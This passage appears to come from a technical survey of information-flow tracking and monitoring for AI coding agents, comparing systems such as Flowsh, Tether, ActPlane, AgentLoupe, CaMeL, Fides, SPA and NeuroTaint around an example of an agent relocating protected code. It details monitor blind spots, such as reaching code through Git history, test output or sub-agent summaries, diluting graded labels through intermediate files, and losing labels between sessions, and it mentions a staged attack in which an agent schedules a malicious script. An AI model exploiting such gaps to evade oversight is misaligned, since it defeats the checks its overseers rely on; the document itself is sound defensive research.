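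This tracking makes each shell call slower. Kim and colleagues timed nine short commands, which took 412–982 ms each in Flowsh and 61–78 ms in a sandbox that allowed everything. Most of the extra time went on working out which files the command had read and looking up their labels. This would add roughly 10 to 28 seconds to a session with 30 shell calls. Complete tasks took 17–34% longer, partly because the agent made more calls to the model. Kim and colleagues suggest preparing sandboxes in advance to save time.

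The sandbox also limits what the agent can do. When a command ends, Flowsh ends every process the command started, so the agent can't leave a development server running. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 21 of Flowsh's 86 failed runs failed because the task needed a background process. The proxy treats each site as a single source, which is too coarse for tracking copied code. A public copy of the protected module may be in only one of GitHub's millions of repositories, so a record of copying needs the full address of each page.

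### Inferring actions from system calls

Tether, from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, also runs each command in a disposable layer and holds back its network requests until the policy allows them. It traces system calls with strace, a standard Linux tool. Flowsh treats everything a command read as an input to everything it wrote, while Tether tries to work out which inputs went into which outputs.

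To do this, it keeps a list of the files that each process has read and passes the list on when one process feeds its output to another. What the process does next determines how Tether logs the action:

- If it writes to a file after reading no others, Tether logs a write.
- If it has read one file, Tether logs a copy from that file to the new one.
- If it has read several, Tether logs a combination of all of them.
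- If it prints to the terminal, Tether logs a read of every file on the list, because the output will enter the model's context.
- If it sends data over the network, Tether logs an upload of every file on the list.

Distinguishing copies from reads helps detect relocated code. When the agent runs `cp core/pricing.py utils/price_helpers.py`, the model may never receive the code, but comparing the two files is enough to detect the copy. `cat core/pricing.py` is a read, because it prints the file. If the agent later writes the functions into `utils/price_helpers.py`, the code has passed through the model, and system calls don't record that step.

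These are inferences from the order of events, so a script that only counts the lines in core/pricing.py and saves the number would also look like a copy. The command `grep -r` opens every file in a directory to search it, so Tether logs reads even of files whose contents `grep` never printed. Such reads of files marked secret or sensitive caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms on its two benchmarks. Sistla and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of monitoring by system calls. A recorder that also saves the printed output can at least correct the error afterwards.

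Some programs move data without the usual read and write calls, through shared memory or a Linux interface called io_uring. Tether blocks both. To keep the log manageable, it leaves out files that every program reads when it starts, and logs standard system directories only as groups. A project with protected code in one of those directories would have to make an exception. Sistla and colleagues say that strace slowed their experiments, though they give no figure, and propose replacing it with something faster, such as eBPF.

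### Lighter recorders

ActPlane uses eBPF to enforce rules in the kernel. It follows the agent and every process that descends from it, marks processes, files and network addresses according to what has influenced them, and can block an operation or end the process responsible. Zheng and colleagues tested it on 190 recorded traces of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three systems that checked only tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. Those three missed almost all the violations in which a harmless-looking command set off the forbidden action in another process. Most of ActPlane's misses came from rules that were too narrow, and after one round of corrections it detected 94.7%.

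With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to the time of a Linux kernel build. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. ActPlane and Flowsh were tested on different tasks, but ActPlane clearly does less work per command, because it keeps no temporary versions of files and doesn't examine their contents. It could block a write to utils/ by a process that had read core/pricing.py, but it couldn't supply the text of the new file for comparison.

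Even a complete kernel log doesn't show which part of the conversation led to an event. AgentSight linked events to the conversation afterwards by matching process ancestry, timing and command arguments. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that this matching fails when there is a long delay between the agent's action and its effect. Suppose the agent adds a line to a build script that copies core/pricing.py into utils/, and a developer runs the build the next day. By then the agent's process has ended, and only the script connects it to the developer's process.

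AgentLoupe intercepts messages to and from the model just before encryption and just after decryption. It assigns an identifier to each chain of events and attaches it to every process the agent starts and every file it writes. A program that later opens or runs one of those files gets the same identifier. In one test, an agent wrote a malicious script and scheduled it to run every hour. When the system's scheduler later ran the script, AgentLoupe traced the resulting network connection back to the original request. The mean overhead on three tasks with Claude Code was between 4.5% and 8%.

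The evidence for AgentLoupe is thinner than the evidence for ActPlane. It consists of two staged attacks, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses real ones. Its identifiers are also coarse. In the scheduling test, five exchanges with the model shared one identifier, but a reviewer investigating copying needs to know the individual step.

Some products record even less. According to the vendor's documentation, grith's *Taint tracking* works with "provenance at the path level". It notes that a session touched a sensitive path, such as a file of passwords, without reading the file's contents, and raises the risk score of later actions connected with that path. The documentation says it won't catch a password that the model has memorised and types out again. Models usually relocate code in the same way. Entries also expire after an hour, so in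 a long session the record of a read at step 5 could be gone before the agent writes the copy.

### What has to count as a read

An agent can get the text of core/pricing.py without opening core/pricing.py. Any of the following can put protected code into the model's context:

- **Search results.** A search prints the lines that match, often with a few lines on either side.
- **Diffs.** A comparison of two versions prints the changed lines and their surroundings, including lines that someone has since deleted.
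- **Version history.** `git show HEAD~3:core/pricing.py` prints an older version of the module. Git keeps old versions in compressed files in its own directory, so a kernel log will show that Git opened one of those and may not mention core/pricing.py at all.
- **Installed packages.** If the project is installed on the machine as a package, there may be a second copy of the module among the installed libraries. Python also keeps compiled copies of modules it has run.
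- **Test output.** When a test fails, the error report usually prints the source lines that led to the failure.
- **Web pages.** A public repository or a documentation site may contain the same code.
- **Saved output.** Some harnesses, including the one that Kim and colleagues built for their tests, automatically save long tool results to files. If the agent prints a long protected module, the harness may create a copy of it that nobody asked for.
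- **Summaries.** A sub-agent can read the module and describe it to the main agent. The harness may also condense an old conversation in which the code appeared.

Tether's treatment of printed output is a good starting point. A search, an ordinary diff or a failing test opens the module and then prints something, so Tether logs a read each time. Older versions and installed copies of the module are harder to track because they are separate files. The owners could declare these files protected too, but protecting Git's entire store would make almost every Git command count as a read.

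Checking the text that reaches the model would be more precise. The harness has every tool result, and the protected module is known in advance, so a recorder could search each result for the module's winnowing fingerprints. This would find the code whether it came from Git, an installed package, an error report or a web page. The recorder should again ignore the function signatures. It would miss fragments too short to leave a fingerprint, so it should supplement the log of opened files.

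Fingerprints don't help with a sub-agent's summary, which may explain the pricing rules in plain English without repeating any code. The recorder has to rely on which agent read the code, so it should log the sub-agent's run as part of the main agent's trajectory and treat the sub-agent's reply as coming from everything the sub-agent had read. The chardet rewrite shows that this is a realistic concern, since Claude's subagents opened the old source files. Tether doesn't yet cover sub-agents, which Sistla and colleagues leave to future work.

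### A minimum record

A usable record can be quite small. For each step it needs to identify the agent, the tool call, the files opened, the text that reached the model and the files changed. It also needs to show any gap in the recording. Here are three steps of the example session, with invented hashes and inode numbers:

| Field | Step 5 | Step 12 | Step 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and parent | main, none | main, none | main, none |
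| Tool call | `cat core/pricing.py` | `pytest tests/` | write utils/price_helpers.py |
| Project files opened | core/pricing.py, inode 4711, hash 9c1e | core/pricing.py, inode 4711, hash 9c1e; test files | none |
| Text that reached the model | the whole module | "8 passed" | "file written" |
| Protected lines in that text | all | none | none |
| Files changed | none | test cache only | utils/price_helpers.py, new, inode 5820, hash e07b |
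| Gaps in the recording | none | none | none |

The test run at step 12 shows why the record needs separate fields for files opened and text received. The tests had to load core/pricing.py, so both Flowsh and Tether would count this step as a read. But the model received only a message that eight tests had passed. If no other entry mentioned the module, there would be no good reason to suspect that the agent had copied it.

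At step 5 the model received the whole module, 13 steps before the agent created utils/price_helpers.py. The order of the entries matters as much as their content, so each step needs a reliable sequence number as well as a clock time. When several agents work at once, each file version also needs its own place in that sequence.

The hashes give a quick test for verbatim copies. If utils/price_helpers.py had the hash 9c1e, it would be identical to core/pricing.py. Different hashes do little to rule out copying, because changing a single character changes the hash, so the recorder should store the text of each new version along with its hash.

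Those stored versions can make content comparison easier. An agent might write the pricing functions verbatim at step 18, rename the variables at step 21 and restructure the code at step 25. The final file might look quite unlike the original, but the version from step 18 would still match the original almost exactly. Flowsh already holds each command's changes in a temporary layer, so a recorder could save them before Flowsh applies them. The recorder would still miss a version that the agent created and rewrote within a single command, because the layer keeps only the final state of each file.

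## Carrying labels from reads to writes

A gate needs a propagation rule to connect the read at step 5 with the new file at step 18 automatically. This rule determines how the label on something the agent read passes to what it writes. Flowsh and Tether use different rules, and the choice affects which files the gate treats as suspect.

### Flowsh's rule

Flowsh gives each shell command a single label, made from everything that could have influenced it. In slightly simplified notation:

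L(cmd) = C ⊔ A ⊔ L(f₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(fₘ) ⊔ L(e₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(eₙ)

The symbol ⊔ is the join. The others are:

- **C** is the context label, the joined label of everything the model has seen so far in the session. It belongs in the formula because the model wrote the command.
- **A** is the argument label. Some agents can insert a stored value into a command without seeing it, and A covers those values. Most commands have no A.
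- **f₁ to fₘ** are the files the command opened, and L(f) is the label stored on each.
- **e₁ to eₙ** are the network origins it contacted, each with a label from the configuration.

If `python tools/make_docs.py` opens a free script and the protected module, the command's label is free ⊔ free ⊔ protected, which is protected. Flowsh puts this label on the command's printed output and on every file the command creates. If the command changes an existing file, Flowsh joins the command's label with the file's old one, so editing a file never lowers its label.

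The policy sets the highest label that each path accepts. Flowsh applies a command's changes only if L(cmd) is no higher than the limit for every changed file, or if the user approves them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this rule labels too much. Flowsh counts every opened file as an input to every output. It also ignores the order of events within a command, so a file that a script wrote before opening core/pricing.py still gets the module's label.

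### Tether's rules

Tether has a separate rule for each kind of action. In the table, C is again the context label, and L(f) is the label on the contents of file *f*.

| Action | New context label | New file label |
|---|---|---|
| Read *f* | C ⊔ L(f) | no change |
| Create *f* | no change | L(f) becomes C |
| Write to *f* | no change | L(f) becomes L(f) ⊔ C |
| Copy *f* to *g* | no change | L(g) becomes L(f) |
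| Combine *f* and *g* into *h* | no change | L(h) becomes L(f) ⊔ L(g) |
| Delete *f* | no change | L(f) returns to the lowest label |

Copying and combining also add a label for the destination's directory, which matters only if the directory's location is itself sensitive.

The important difference from Flowsh is that Tether's copy rule leaves out C. Suppose the model has already read core/pricing.py and then runs `cp templates/form.py utils/form.py`. Tether labels the new file "free", as the template is labeled. Flowsh labels it "protected", because its formula includes C for every command. Tether's label is better for detecting copied code, since every byte of the new file came from the template. The model's decision to copy that template may still have depended on the pricing module, and Sistla and colleagues accept that Tether cannot reliably control such implicit flows.

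### A label for core/pricing.py

Both systems let users define new labels, so either could carry one that means "may derive from core/pricing.py". Neither system was designed to detect copied code, and the rules below apply the published designs to that task.

Flowsh reads its labels from a short Python file with three functions: one that compares two labels, one that joins them, and one that returns the highest label. With sets of module names as labels, the file could be:

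```
def leq(a, b):  return set(a) <= set(b)
def join(a, b): return sorted(set(a) | set(b))
def top():      return ["pricing"]
```

The owners would store the label `["pricing"]` on core/pricing.py and give all other files and websites the empty label `[]`. Paths under core/ would accept labels up to `["pricing"]`, and all other paths would accept only `[]`. Network requests would accept either label, because the rule is about where code appears in the repository.

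Tether needs more care. Its published sample policy allows a write if the context label is no higher than the label on the destination file. This protects existing files, but a new file takes the context label when the agent creates it, so under these rules the write that follows would always pass. The rule has to compare the context with a fixed label for the path instead, which is what Denning called static binding:

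```
rule no_relocation : on write(dest, k)
  if Taint ⊑ Free ∨ dest ∈ Core
  then allow else deny "may derive from core/pricing.py"
```

Taint is Tether's name for the context label, ⊑ means "is no higher than", ∨ means "or", and Core is the set of paths under core/.

Copies and combinations need their own rules, which should check the context label as well as the labels of the source files. Otherwise the agent could run a script that opens one free file and then writes out pricing functions that the model had typed into the command, and Tether would log this as a copy of the free file. However, the extra check would also make the gate refuse the harmless copy of templates/form.py after step 5.

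Both versions need exceptions for files that ordinary tools write. For example, `pytest` loads core/pricing.py and then updates a cache outside core/, which the rule would forbid. Tether's benchmark policy already exempts Python's cache files from its ban on changing protected paths, and the same exemption would work here. The cache would keep its label and pass it on to anything that read it, so an agent could not remove the label by copying code through the cache.

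How well such a rule works in practice is unknown, because neither group tested its system on relocated code.

### The example, worked twice

Suppose first that the agent never looks at the module. At step 5 it runs `cp core/pricing.py utils/price_helpers.py`, and then it writes the 11 other files. Tether logs the command as a copy and gives the new file the pricing label. The agent's context and the other 11 files stay free of that label, so the gate correctly refuses only the write to `utils/price_helpers.py`.

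Flowsh also labels the copy, but it puts the same label on the command's output. `cp` normally prints nothing, but if the harness adds that empty output's label to the context, the 11 later files get the label too.

Now take the original session, in which the model reads the module at step 5 and writes all 12 files itself. The read raises the context label from free to pricing. Every later write passes that label on, so both systems label all 12 files:

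| Session | Files with the label | Copies among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script copies the module, Tether | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Script copies the module, Flowsh with output shown to the model | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Model reads the module, then writes, either system | 12 | 1 | 8% |

Precision is the share of labelled files that are copies, here 1/12. The gate blocks the copy, but it also blocks the 11 files that aren't copies. If the agent wrote 40 files after the read and only one was a copy, precision would fall to 2.5%. Agents usually copy by reading and then writing, so low precision is the expected result in practice.

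Both systems count a test run as a read of core/pricing.py, so after one run they label everything the model writes, even if the agent never opens the module itself.

The label still narrows the search. Files that the agent wrote before step 5 don't have it. It also identifies the module to compare against, so checking 12 new files in a project with 50 protected modules takes 12 comparisons instead of 600. A pricing label is a good reason to compare a file with core/pricing.py, but not to reject the file.

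### Label creep

Label creep is the spread of a label to nearly everything, until it no longer tells cases apart. It results from combining labels with a join. *APPA* (2026), a flow-control system for agents, formally states that each new input either leaves a trajectory's label unchanged or makes it more restrictive, and that with a finite set of labels the changes eventually stop. With one protected module, the label can change only once, so if the context gains the label at step 5, it keeps it for the rest of the trajectory.

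*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the same thing label explosion and traces it to the language model. When a model receives text from several sources together, a tracker currently has to assume that the output depends on all of them. Nothing separates two files in a model's context the way an ordinary program can separate two variables.

Flowsh's results show how often this can keep an agent from finishing its task. Kim and colleagues ran it on office tasks with nobody available to approve exceptions. It completed all 24 runs of tasks whose inputs were all trusted or all public. It completed 6 of 27 runs when a task combined untrusted and confidential inputs, which made the joined label restrictive in both respects. In most of the failures, Flowsh had blocked a network request or a call to an outside service. A copying rule would probably block more, because coding agents write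 source files far more often than office agents send data out.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated agent systems of different layouts, sizes and compositions in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Some designs lost less usefulness than others, but design alone could not fully prevent the loss, so the researchers argue that systems also need ways to remove labels. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unjustified labels on one small agent by testing which inputs mattered, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. The remedies below keep labels from spreading in the first place.

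### Hiding protected text from the planner

One approach splits the agent in two, a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model decides what to do and can use tools, but never sees labelled text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known example. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. To extract information from a document, the program calls the quarantined model, which returns it in a structured form. CaMeL stores the result as a variable, along with lists of its sources and of who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these lists for every argument.

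This keeps labels attached to individual values, which the running example lacks. If the text of utils/price_helpers.py came from core/pricing.py, its list of sources would include that module and the gate could refuse the write. The other 11 writes would have their own lists. But the plan then can't depend on what the tools return. A coding agent usually has to read an error message before it knows what to change next, so a fixed program would suit few coding tasks.

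Fides, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, is more flexible. It hides a tool result in a variable only when showing it would raise the context label, so the planner can still read ordinary files directly. At step 5, Fides would store the contents of core/pricing.py in a variable and leave the context label unchanged. The planner could then have the quarantined model answer questions about the module, or open the variable, which would raise the label for the rest of the session.

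Kolluri and colleagues measured how much this helps on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as handling email and payments. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that simply labelled its context completed 35.5% of tasks without needing human approval, Fides completed 50.1%, and their own agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. Prudentia uses the same hidden variables as Fides, but it is given its current label and the policy, and must justify opening a variable before doing so.

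The idea behind Prudentia transfers well to coding. If an agent can predict that reading core/pricing.py will label every file it writes afterwards, it can first write the files that don't need it. If 7 of the 12 files don't involve prices, writing them before the read leaves 5 labelled files, and precision rises from 8% to 20%. This requires no new mechanisms, but it depends on the agent planning well.

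Hiding the module is less effective at keeping labels off the files that call it. To write an order form that uses the pricing functions, the planner needs their interface. If it gets this from the quarantined model, the answer carries the module's label, and so does any file built from that answer. Fides can restrict the quarantined model's answers to a set form. A free-text answer could contain the whole module, but a yes-or-no answer to "does this function reject negative quantities?" can't contain a function body, so a copying rule could reasonably leave it unlabelled.

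### Planning before anything is read

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, go further and check the whole plan before any tool runs. For each request, the planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step, including tool calls, calls to a quarantined model, conditions and loops. A checker then works through the plan and gives each step a label:

L(step) = P ⊔ L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ)

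Here x₁ to xₙ are the values that the step uses, and P is the label of the conditions that determine whether it runs. When a plan contains "if the pricing module rejects negative quantities, write a check into the form", the write gets the module's label through P even if the text it writes is free. SPA can follow the implicit flows that Denning and Denning found in ordinary programs because the plan is a program that a checker can read.

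SPA also keeps labels across requests. It stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of the result's form, what it represents and which request produced it. When a new plan retrieves the result, the label comes with it. The quarantined model can't remove a label, because its output inherits the labels of its inputs.

The label checks were costly. On AgentDojo, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without them and 29.0% with them. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, the figures were 62.5% and 35.3%. Most of the loss came from plans that passed untrusted tool results to actions requiring trusted input. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.4% of runs even without the checks, so there was little left for them to prevent. Girrens and Wang note that the attack they used only weakly tests the danger of stored data.

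A copying rule would restrict other actions, so the losses would be different. SPA's more basic problem with code is that it never revises a plan after seeing a result, and most programming work requires an agent to read a failing test and try again. SPA would suit a fixed routine, such as regenerating documentation from core/pricing.py every night.

### An interface file and separate contexts

In SPA, a planner can decide how to use a stored result from its description, without seeing the result. This suggests a more useful approach for coding, since programmers use modules in much the same way. They need the interface but seldom the code inside.

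The owners of core/pricing.py could put its interface in a separate file and declare that file free, which would be a small, deliberate declassification. Python has a format for such files, called stubs. A script could generate the stub, but under Flowsh the maintainer would have to run the script outside the agent's sandbox, because any command inside the sandbox that opened the module would pass the module's label to the stub, and Flowsh discards labels that a command tries to set for itself.

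With a stub, the agent could write the order form and the other 10 files that contain no copied code without having protected code in its context. It would rarely open the full module, so the label would again help identify possible copying. If the agent opened core/pricing.py at step 15 and created utils/price_helpers.py at step 18, only the files written after step 15 would carry the label.

The stub solves only part of the problem, because the tests still load the real module. The harness could run them through a trusted tool that returns only each test's name and whether it passed. If a test fails and the agent needs the full error report, the context would get the label when the report is added. A less strict harness could label tool output only if it contains the module's winnowing fingerprints, which would leave a message such as "8 passed" unlabeled but miss paraphrases of the module.

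Some tasks, such as fixing a bug in the protected module, require the full module. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a way to confine the label to that work. The main agent starts a sub-agent, which reads the protected data in its own context. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent can use tools, because the system checks each call against the sub-agent's label. The sub-agent returns a labelled result, which the main agent can't inspect without raising its own label.

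Suppose a sub-agent reads core/pricing.py and writes the three files that depend on its details, one of which is the relocated copy. The main agent writes the other nine. Only the sub-agent's three files carry the label, so precision is 33%. This arrangement makes coordination harder, because the sub-agent has to be told about the task from the beginning and the main agent can't read the three files afterwards without taking on their label. A short report in a fixed format, listing the new files and their function names, would often be enough for the main agent to continue.

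Stubs, restricted test output and separate contexts seem better suited to coding than a planner that never sees protected text, because they let the agent see the interface, work from test results and open the module when it has to. This is an inference from how the systems work, and the published results come mainly from office tasks.

### Finer and graded labels

Labels could also cover pieces of code smaller than a file. Flowsh puts one label on a whole file, so adding a single function from core/pricing.py to a 3,000-line file labels every line. Separate labels for each function would show a reviewer where to look. They could also distinguish the module's harmless constants from its discount rules.

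Finer labels help less once the text is in the model's context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling parts of the context by message or by origin, but the model still processes those parts together. If the context contains 20 labelled functions, the next file the agent writes gets all 20 labels unless there is evidence of which functions influenced it.

The same paper proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones. Each output would carry an estimate of how much information it contains about each labelled input. In an invented example, the relocated copy of core/pricing.py might get 0.9 for that file, an order form that calls the module 0.2, and an unrelated configuration file 0.01. A gate could then stop the copy and ignore the configuration file. The paper presents this as a research direction and gives no method for calculating such estimates for a language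 model.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) already uses a kind of graded label that records the source, the time of the read and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score doesn't measure how much protected code a file contains. For example, a tracker might assign a score of 1 to a file that appears to contain one tax rate from core/pricing.py, and 0.5 to another that appears to contain the entire discount algorithm. The second file deserves more attention, so a rule against copying needs both the confidence score and the amount.

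Graded labels also need a new version of the join. If a system multiplies the grades along a chain of files, an agent could pass the code through four intermediate files, each with a grade of 0.5, and reduce the final grade to about 0.06 even if the code survived intact. Taking the highest grade along the chain would prevent this, but then grades would never fall and label creep would return. A better system would grade each new file by comparing it directly with the original source, instead of carrying grades from file to file.

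### Labels that outlast the conversation

A new session starts with no labels on its context, but the files from the last session are still there. Suppose that on Monday the agent reads core/pricing.py and saves the main functions in docs/notes.md. On Tuesday, in a new session, it opens the notes and writes utils/price_helpers.py. Tuesday's trajectory contains no read of core/pricing.py, so the new file will look independent of it unless the notes have kept their label.

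The same applies to anything that carries text between sessions, such as a saved conversation summary or an agent's memory file. In a similar example from Girrens and Wang, an agent stores an invoice with an attacker's account number on Monday, and the number becomes dangerous only on Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay.

Flowsh stores each label in the file's extended attributes, a small area that Linux keeps alongside the file's inode for extra information. The label therefore remains after the session ends or the computer restarts. Tether keeps its labels in the monitor's own memory, and ActPlane keeps them in the kernel. Kim and colleagues point out that neither system's paper explains how file labels persist between sessions.

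When a system stores labels, it matters what the system assumes about unlabelled files. Flowsh cautiously treats them as untrusted and private. A copy detector that was equally cautious would assume that every unlabelled file may derive from core/pricing.py, which would make the whole repository suspect on the first day. The detector therefore has to treat unlabelled files as free of protected code, so when a label is lost, it misses the copy without any warning.

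Persistence also makes label creep worse. If a reviewer approves the 11 files that contain no copied code but leaves their labels in place, any later session that opens one of them will label what it writes afterward. After a few weeks, much of the repository could carry the pricing label, including files whose authors never opened the module. A label should therefore persist across conversations until a review clears the file.

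## Testing whether a read shaped a write

The pricing label on the 12 new files shows that the agent had access to core/pricing.py when it wrote them, but not that it used the module for any particular file. In Wang and colleagues' graph of an agent's run, a path along which content could have flowed likewise gives only a "candidate" link, meaning that the source may have contributed.

An influence test checks one read and one write for evidence that the read shaped the write. It can compare their contents or examine what would change if the read were removed. Files that show no sign of influence are no longer flagged, so a reviewer has fewer to check.

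### NeuroTaint's graph of possible sources

*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, a system that runs both kinds of test on a finished trajectory to find out whether an attacker's text influenced a sensitive action, such as sending an email or running code.

NeuroTaint first builds a graph with one node for each tool call. Each node records the tool, its arguments, the labels on its data and the session. When a label passes from one call to another, NeuroTaint adds an edge that records the label, the kind of check that found the link and a confidence score. If the agent saves text to its memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves the text in a later session.

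NeuroTaint restores labels without raising an alert. When the agent reaches a sink, NeuroTaint collects every source with a path to that sink. In the example, it would trace the write to utils/price_helpers.py at step 18 back to the read at step 5.

### Four comparisons of content

NeuroTaint then looks for the source's content in the write. It has four checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Planted token.** NeuroTaint appends a random identifier, such as NT-7f3a-9c2e, to the text that a source returns. If the identifier turns up in the write, the text almost certainly came from that source.
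2. **Longest common subsequence.** This check finds the longest series of items that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
3. **Embedding similarity.** A small language model converts each text into a vector. NeuroTaint measures the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and usually requires at least 0.60. This can catch a paraphrase that shares few words with the source.
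4. **Chunked comparison.** One relevant paragraph may hardly affect the vector of a long document. NeuroTaint therefore splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each group with the write.

The formula for the second check is:

`score = |LCS(source, write)| / min(|source|, |write|)`

It works poorly on code at that threshold. Take three lines of six tokens each:

```
return price - price * rate          # core/pricing.py
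return amount - amount * discount    # renamed copy
return stock - reserved * 2          # unrelated
```

The renamed copy shares `return`, `-` and `*` with the original, in that order, so it scores 3/6 = 0.5. The unrelated line shares the same three tokens and also scores 0.5. Both scores are far above the 0.15 threshold, which suits short English arguments better than program text. Because the check divides by the shorter length and can match tokens from anywhere in the longer text, even an unrelated ten-token function may score close to 1 against a 600-token module.

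### Asking what would have happened

If all four comparisons find nothing, there may still be an implicit flow, so NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual check. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and leaves the rest of the history unchanged. It then shows a language model both histories and asks whether the agent would have made the same call with the same arguments. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports an influence. When several sources lead to the same write, it tests them one at a time.

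NeuroTaint tests whether a read shaped a write by having a judge model predict what the agent would do, rather than by rerunning the agent. One example in *Ghost in the Agent* describes it as querying the agent again, but the published prompt is for the judge's prediction. The confidence score is also the judge's own estimate, and nobody has calibrated it against actual outcomes.

Published results give reason to test such a judge before trusting it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs on which the best method identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found that reasoning models such as o4-mini could predict almost perfectly what a program would do when they could see every variable, but got fewer than half of the answers right when they first had to infer a hidden value from what had already happened.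 Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better. Small models can also say yes to almost everything. In *Sightline*, Qwen3-8B was asked whether an output reflected a given input and said yes for more than 98% of pairs, so a judge like that would clear almost no files.

The wording of NeuroTaint's question causes another problem for code, because the arguments of a file write include the whole text of the file. An order form that calls the pricing functions would almost certainly have been different if the agent had never seen the module, even if only by a function name. An accurate judge would have to answer no, so NeuroTaint would report the form along with the copy.

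### Results on TaintBench

NeuroTaint was tested on its own benchmark, TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 in each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from a source is supposed to reach or influence the sink. In the other half, the agent uses both a source and a sink, but nothing should pass between them. Each scenario was run five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, and the majority result was used.

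NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and found 93.5% of the real flows (a recall of 0.935). Its developers compared it with Fides, which had a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540. Fides treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow. Half of the scenarios contain a flow, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5. Fides's precision was barely higher, which suggests that a path alone is very weak evidence, and the pricing label has the same weakness.

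The table groups the 200 real flows by the evidence needed to find them.

| Evidence | Scenarios | NeuroTaint recall | Fides recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted token | 15 | 100% | 60% |
| Partly copied text | 45 | 100% | 80% |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 88.2% | 47.1% |
| Match with part of a long source | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| Counterfactual judgement | 40 | 92.5% | 42.5% |

Of the 13 flows NeuroTaint missed, ten depended on similar meaning. In the other three, the source had changed the agent's action but left little trace in the arguments. In seven of the ten, the agent had paraphrased the content through several steps. An agent that summarises core/pricing.py, plans from the summary and then writes new code would produce a similar chain.

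The false alarms are more worrying for code, because files in one repository are often about the same topic. NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms in 200 harmless scenarios, a rate of 8%. Fourteen of them came from the 14 scenarios where the output was on the same topic as the source but didn't derive from it. Of the other two, one came from the 140 ordinary harmless scenarios and one from the six where the model could have produced the output from its own knowledge. The remaining 40 scenarios produced none.

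Other features of the benchmark make its rates hard to apply elsewhere. The developers wrote both the scenarios and the detector, although they fixed the labels before comparing the systems. The labels record what each scenario was meant to cause, so a scenario in which nothing flowed can count as a miss. Recall fell to 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, which the developers attribute to stronger agents stopping some attacks before they reach a sink. The developers also report an embedding threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies", against 0.60 for ordinary comparisons. If the harmless scenarios got this stricter setting, the reported false-alarm rate is too low, because in real use nobody knows in advance which writes are harmless. TaintBench includes tools that write files, but it does not test whether an agent copied code.

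### Measuring influence from the model's probabilities

A test can replace a judge with a calculation of how likely the model would have been to write the same text without the source. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) used this calculation in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* to reduce label creep, keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output.

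The test calculates the perplexity of a finished output twice, once with the full context and once without the labelled inputs. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the output's tokens, so a lower value means that the text is more predictable to the model. If removing the labelled inputs raises perplexity by no more than a tolerance, λ, the output doesn't need the label.

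Suppose that λ is 0.2, the value Siddiqui and colleagues used for agents. In this invented example, a configuration file and the relocated copy both have a mean token probability of 0.8 when core/pricing.py is in the context:

| File | Mean probability without the module | Perplexity with it | Perplexity without it | Increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 0.08 | drop the label |
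| utils/price_helpers.py | 0.40 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 | keep the label |

Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a short copy in a long file can go undetected. If 30 of 3,000 tokens are copied, and only their probabilities fall, from 0.8 to 0.2, perplexity rises by less than 0.02. A project would need to score each function separately.

Because the estimate can be wrong, Siddiqui and colleagues have the system discard the original output and generate a new one from the reduced context before dropping a label. The new output can't depend on the labelled inputs, because the model didn't receive them when generating it. A bad estimate may lower the quality of the output, but it can't produce a false label, even if an attacker deliberately misleads the test.

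Under a copying rule, the new file would count as an independent implementation based on the session alone, although the model might still know the module from its training. But the system would have to remove a lot of context, because by step 18 everything the model has written since step 5 carries the label, including its plans and the other new files. Generating a file without that context is much like starting a new session, which would work for a self-contained helper but not for a file that has to work with the others.

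Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on 40 short conversations with an agent. The label was unnecessary in 20 of them, and the method relaxed it in 17 with the smaller of two Llama-2 models and 19 with the larger. Asking the models which documents had influenced them relaxed the label in only 9 and 16, respectively. Results were worse on questions about pairs of news articles, where the method found the more permissive label in 57% of the possible cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. About a fifth of the labels it relaxed should have stayed. Accuracy also depended heavily on λ, and the best value differed between datasets, so a project would have to tune λ on its own code.

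### When the source appears more than once

Removing a source reveals little about whether the agent used it if another copy remains in the context. *Sightline* measured this effect by adding two extra copies of an input to a prompt. With one copy, removing the input distinguished used inputs from unused ones with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.97, depending on the model. With three copies, removing only the original gave an AUC of 0.54 to 0.69, not far above guessing.

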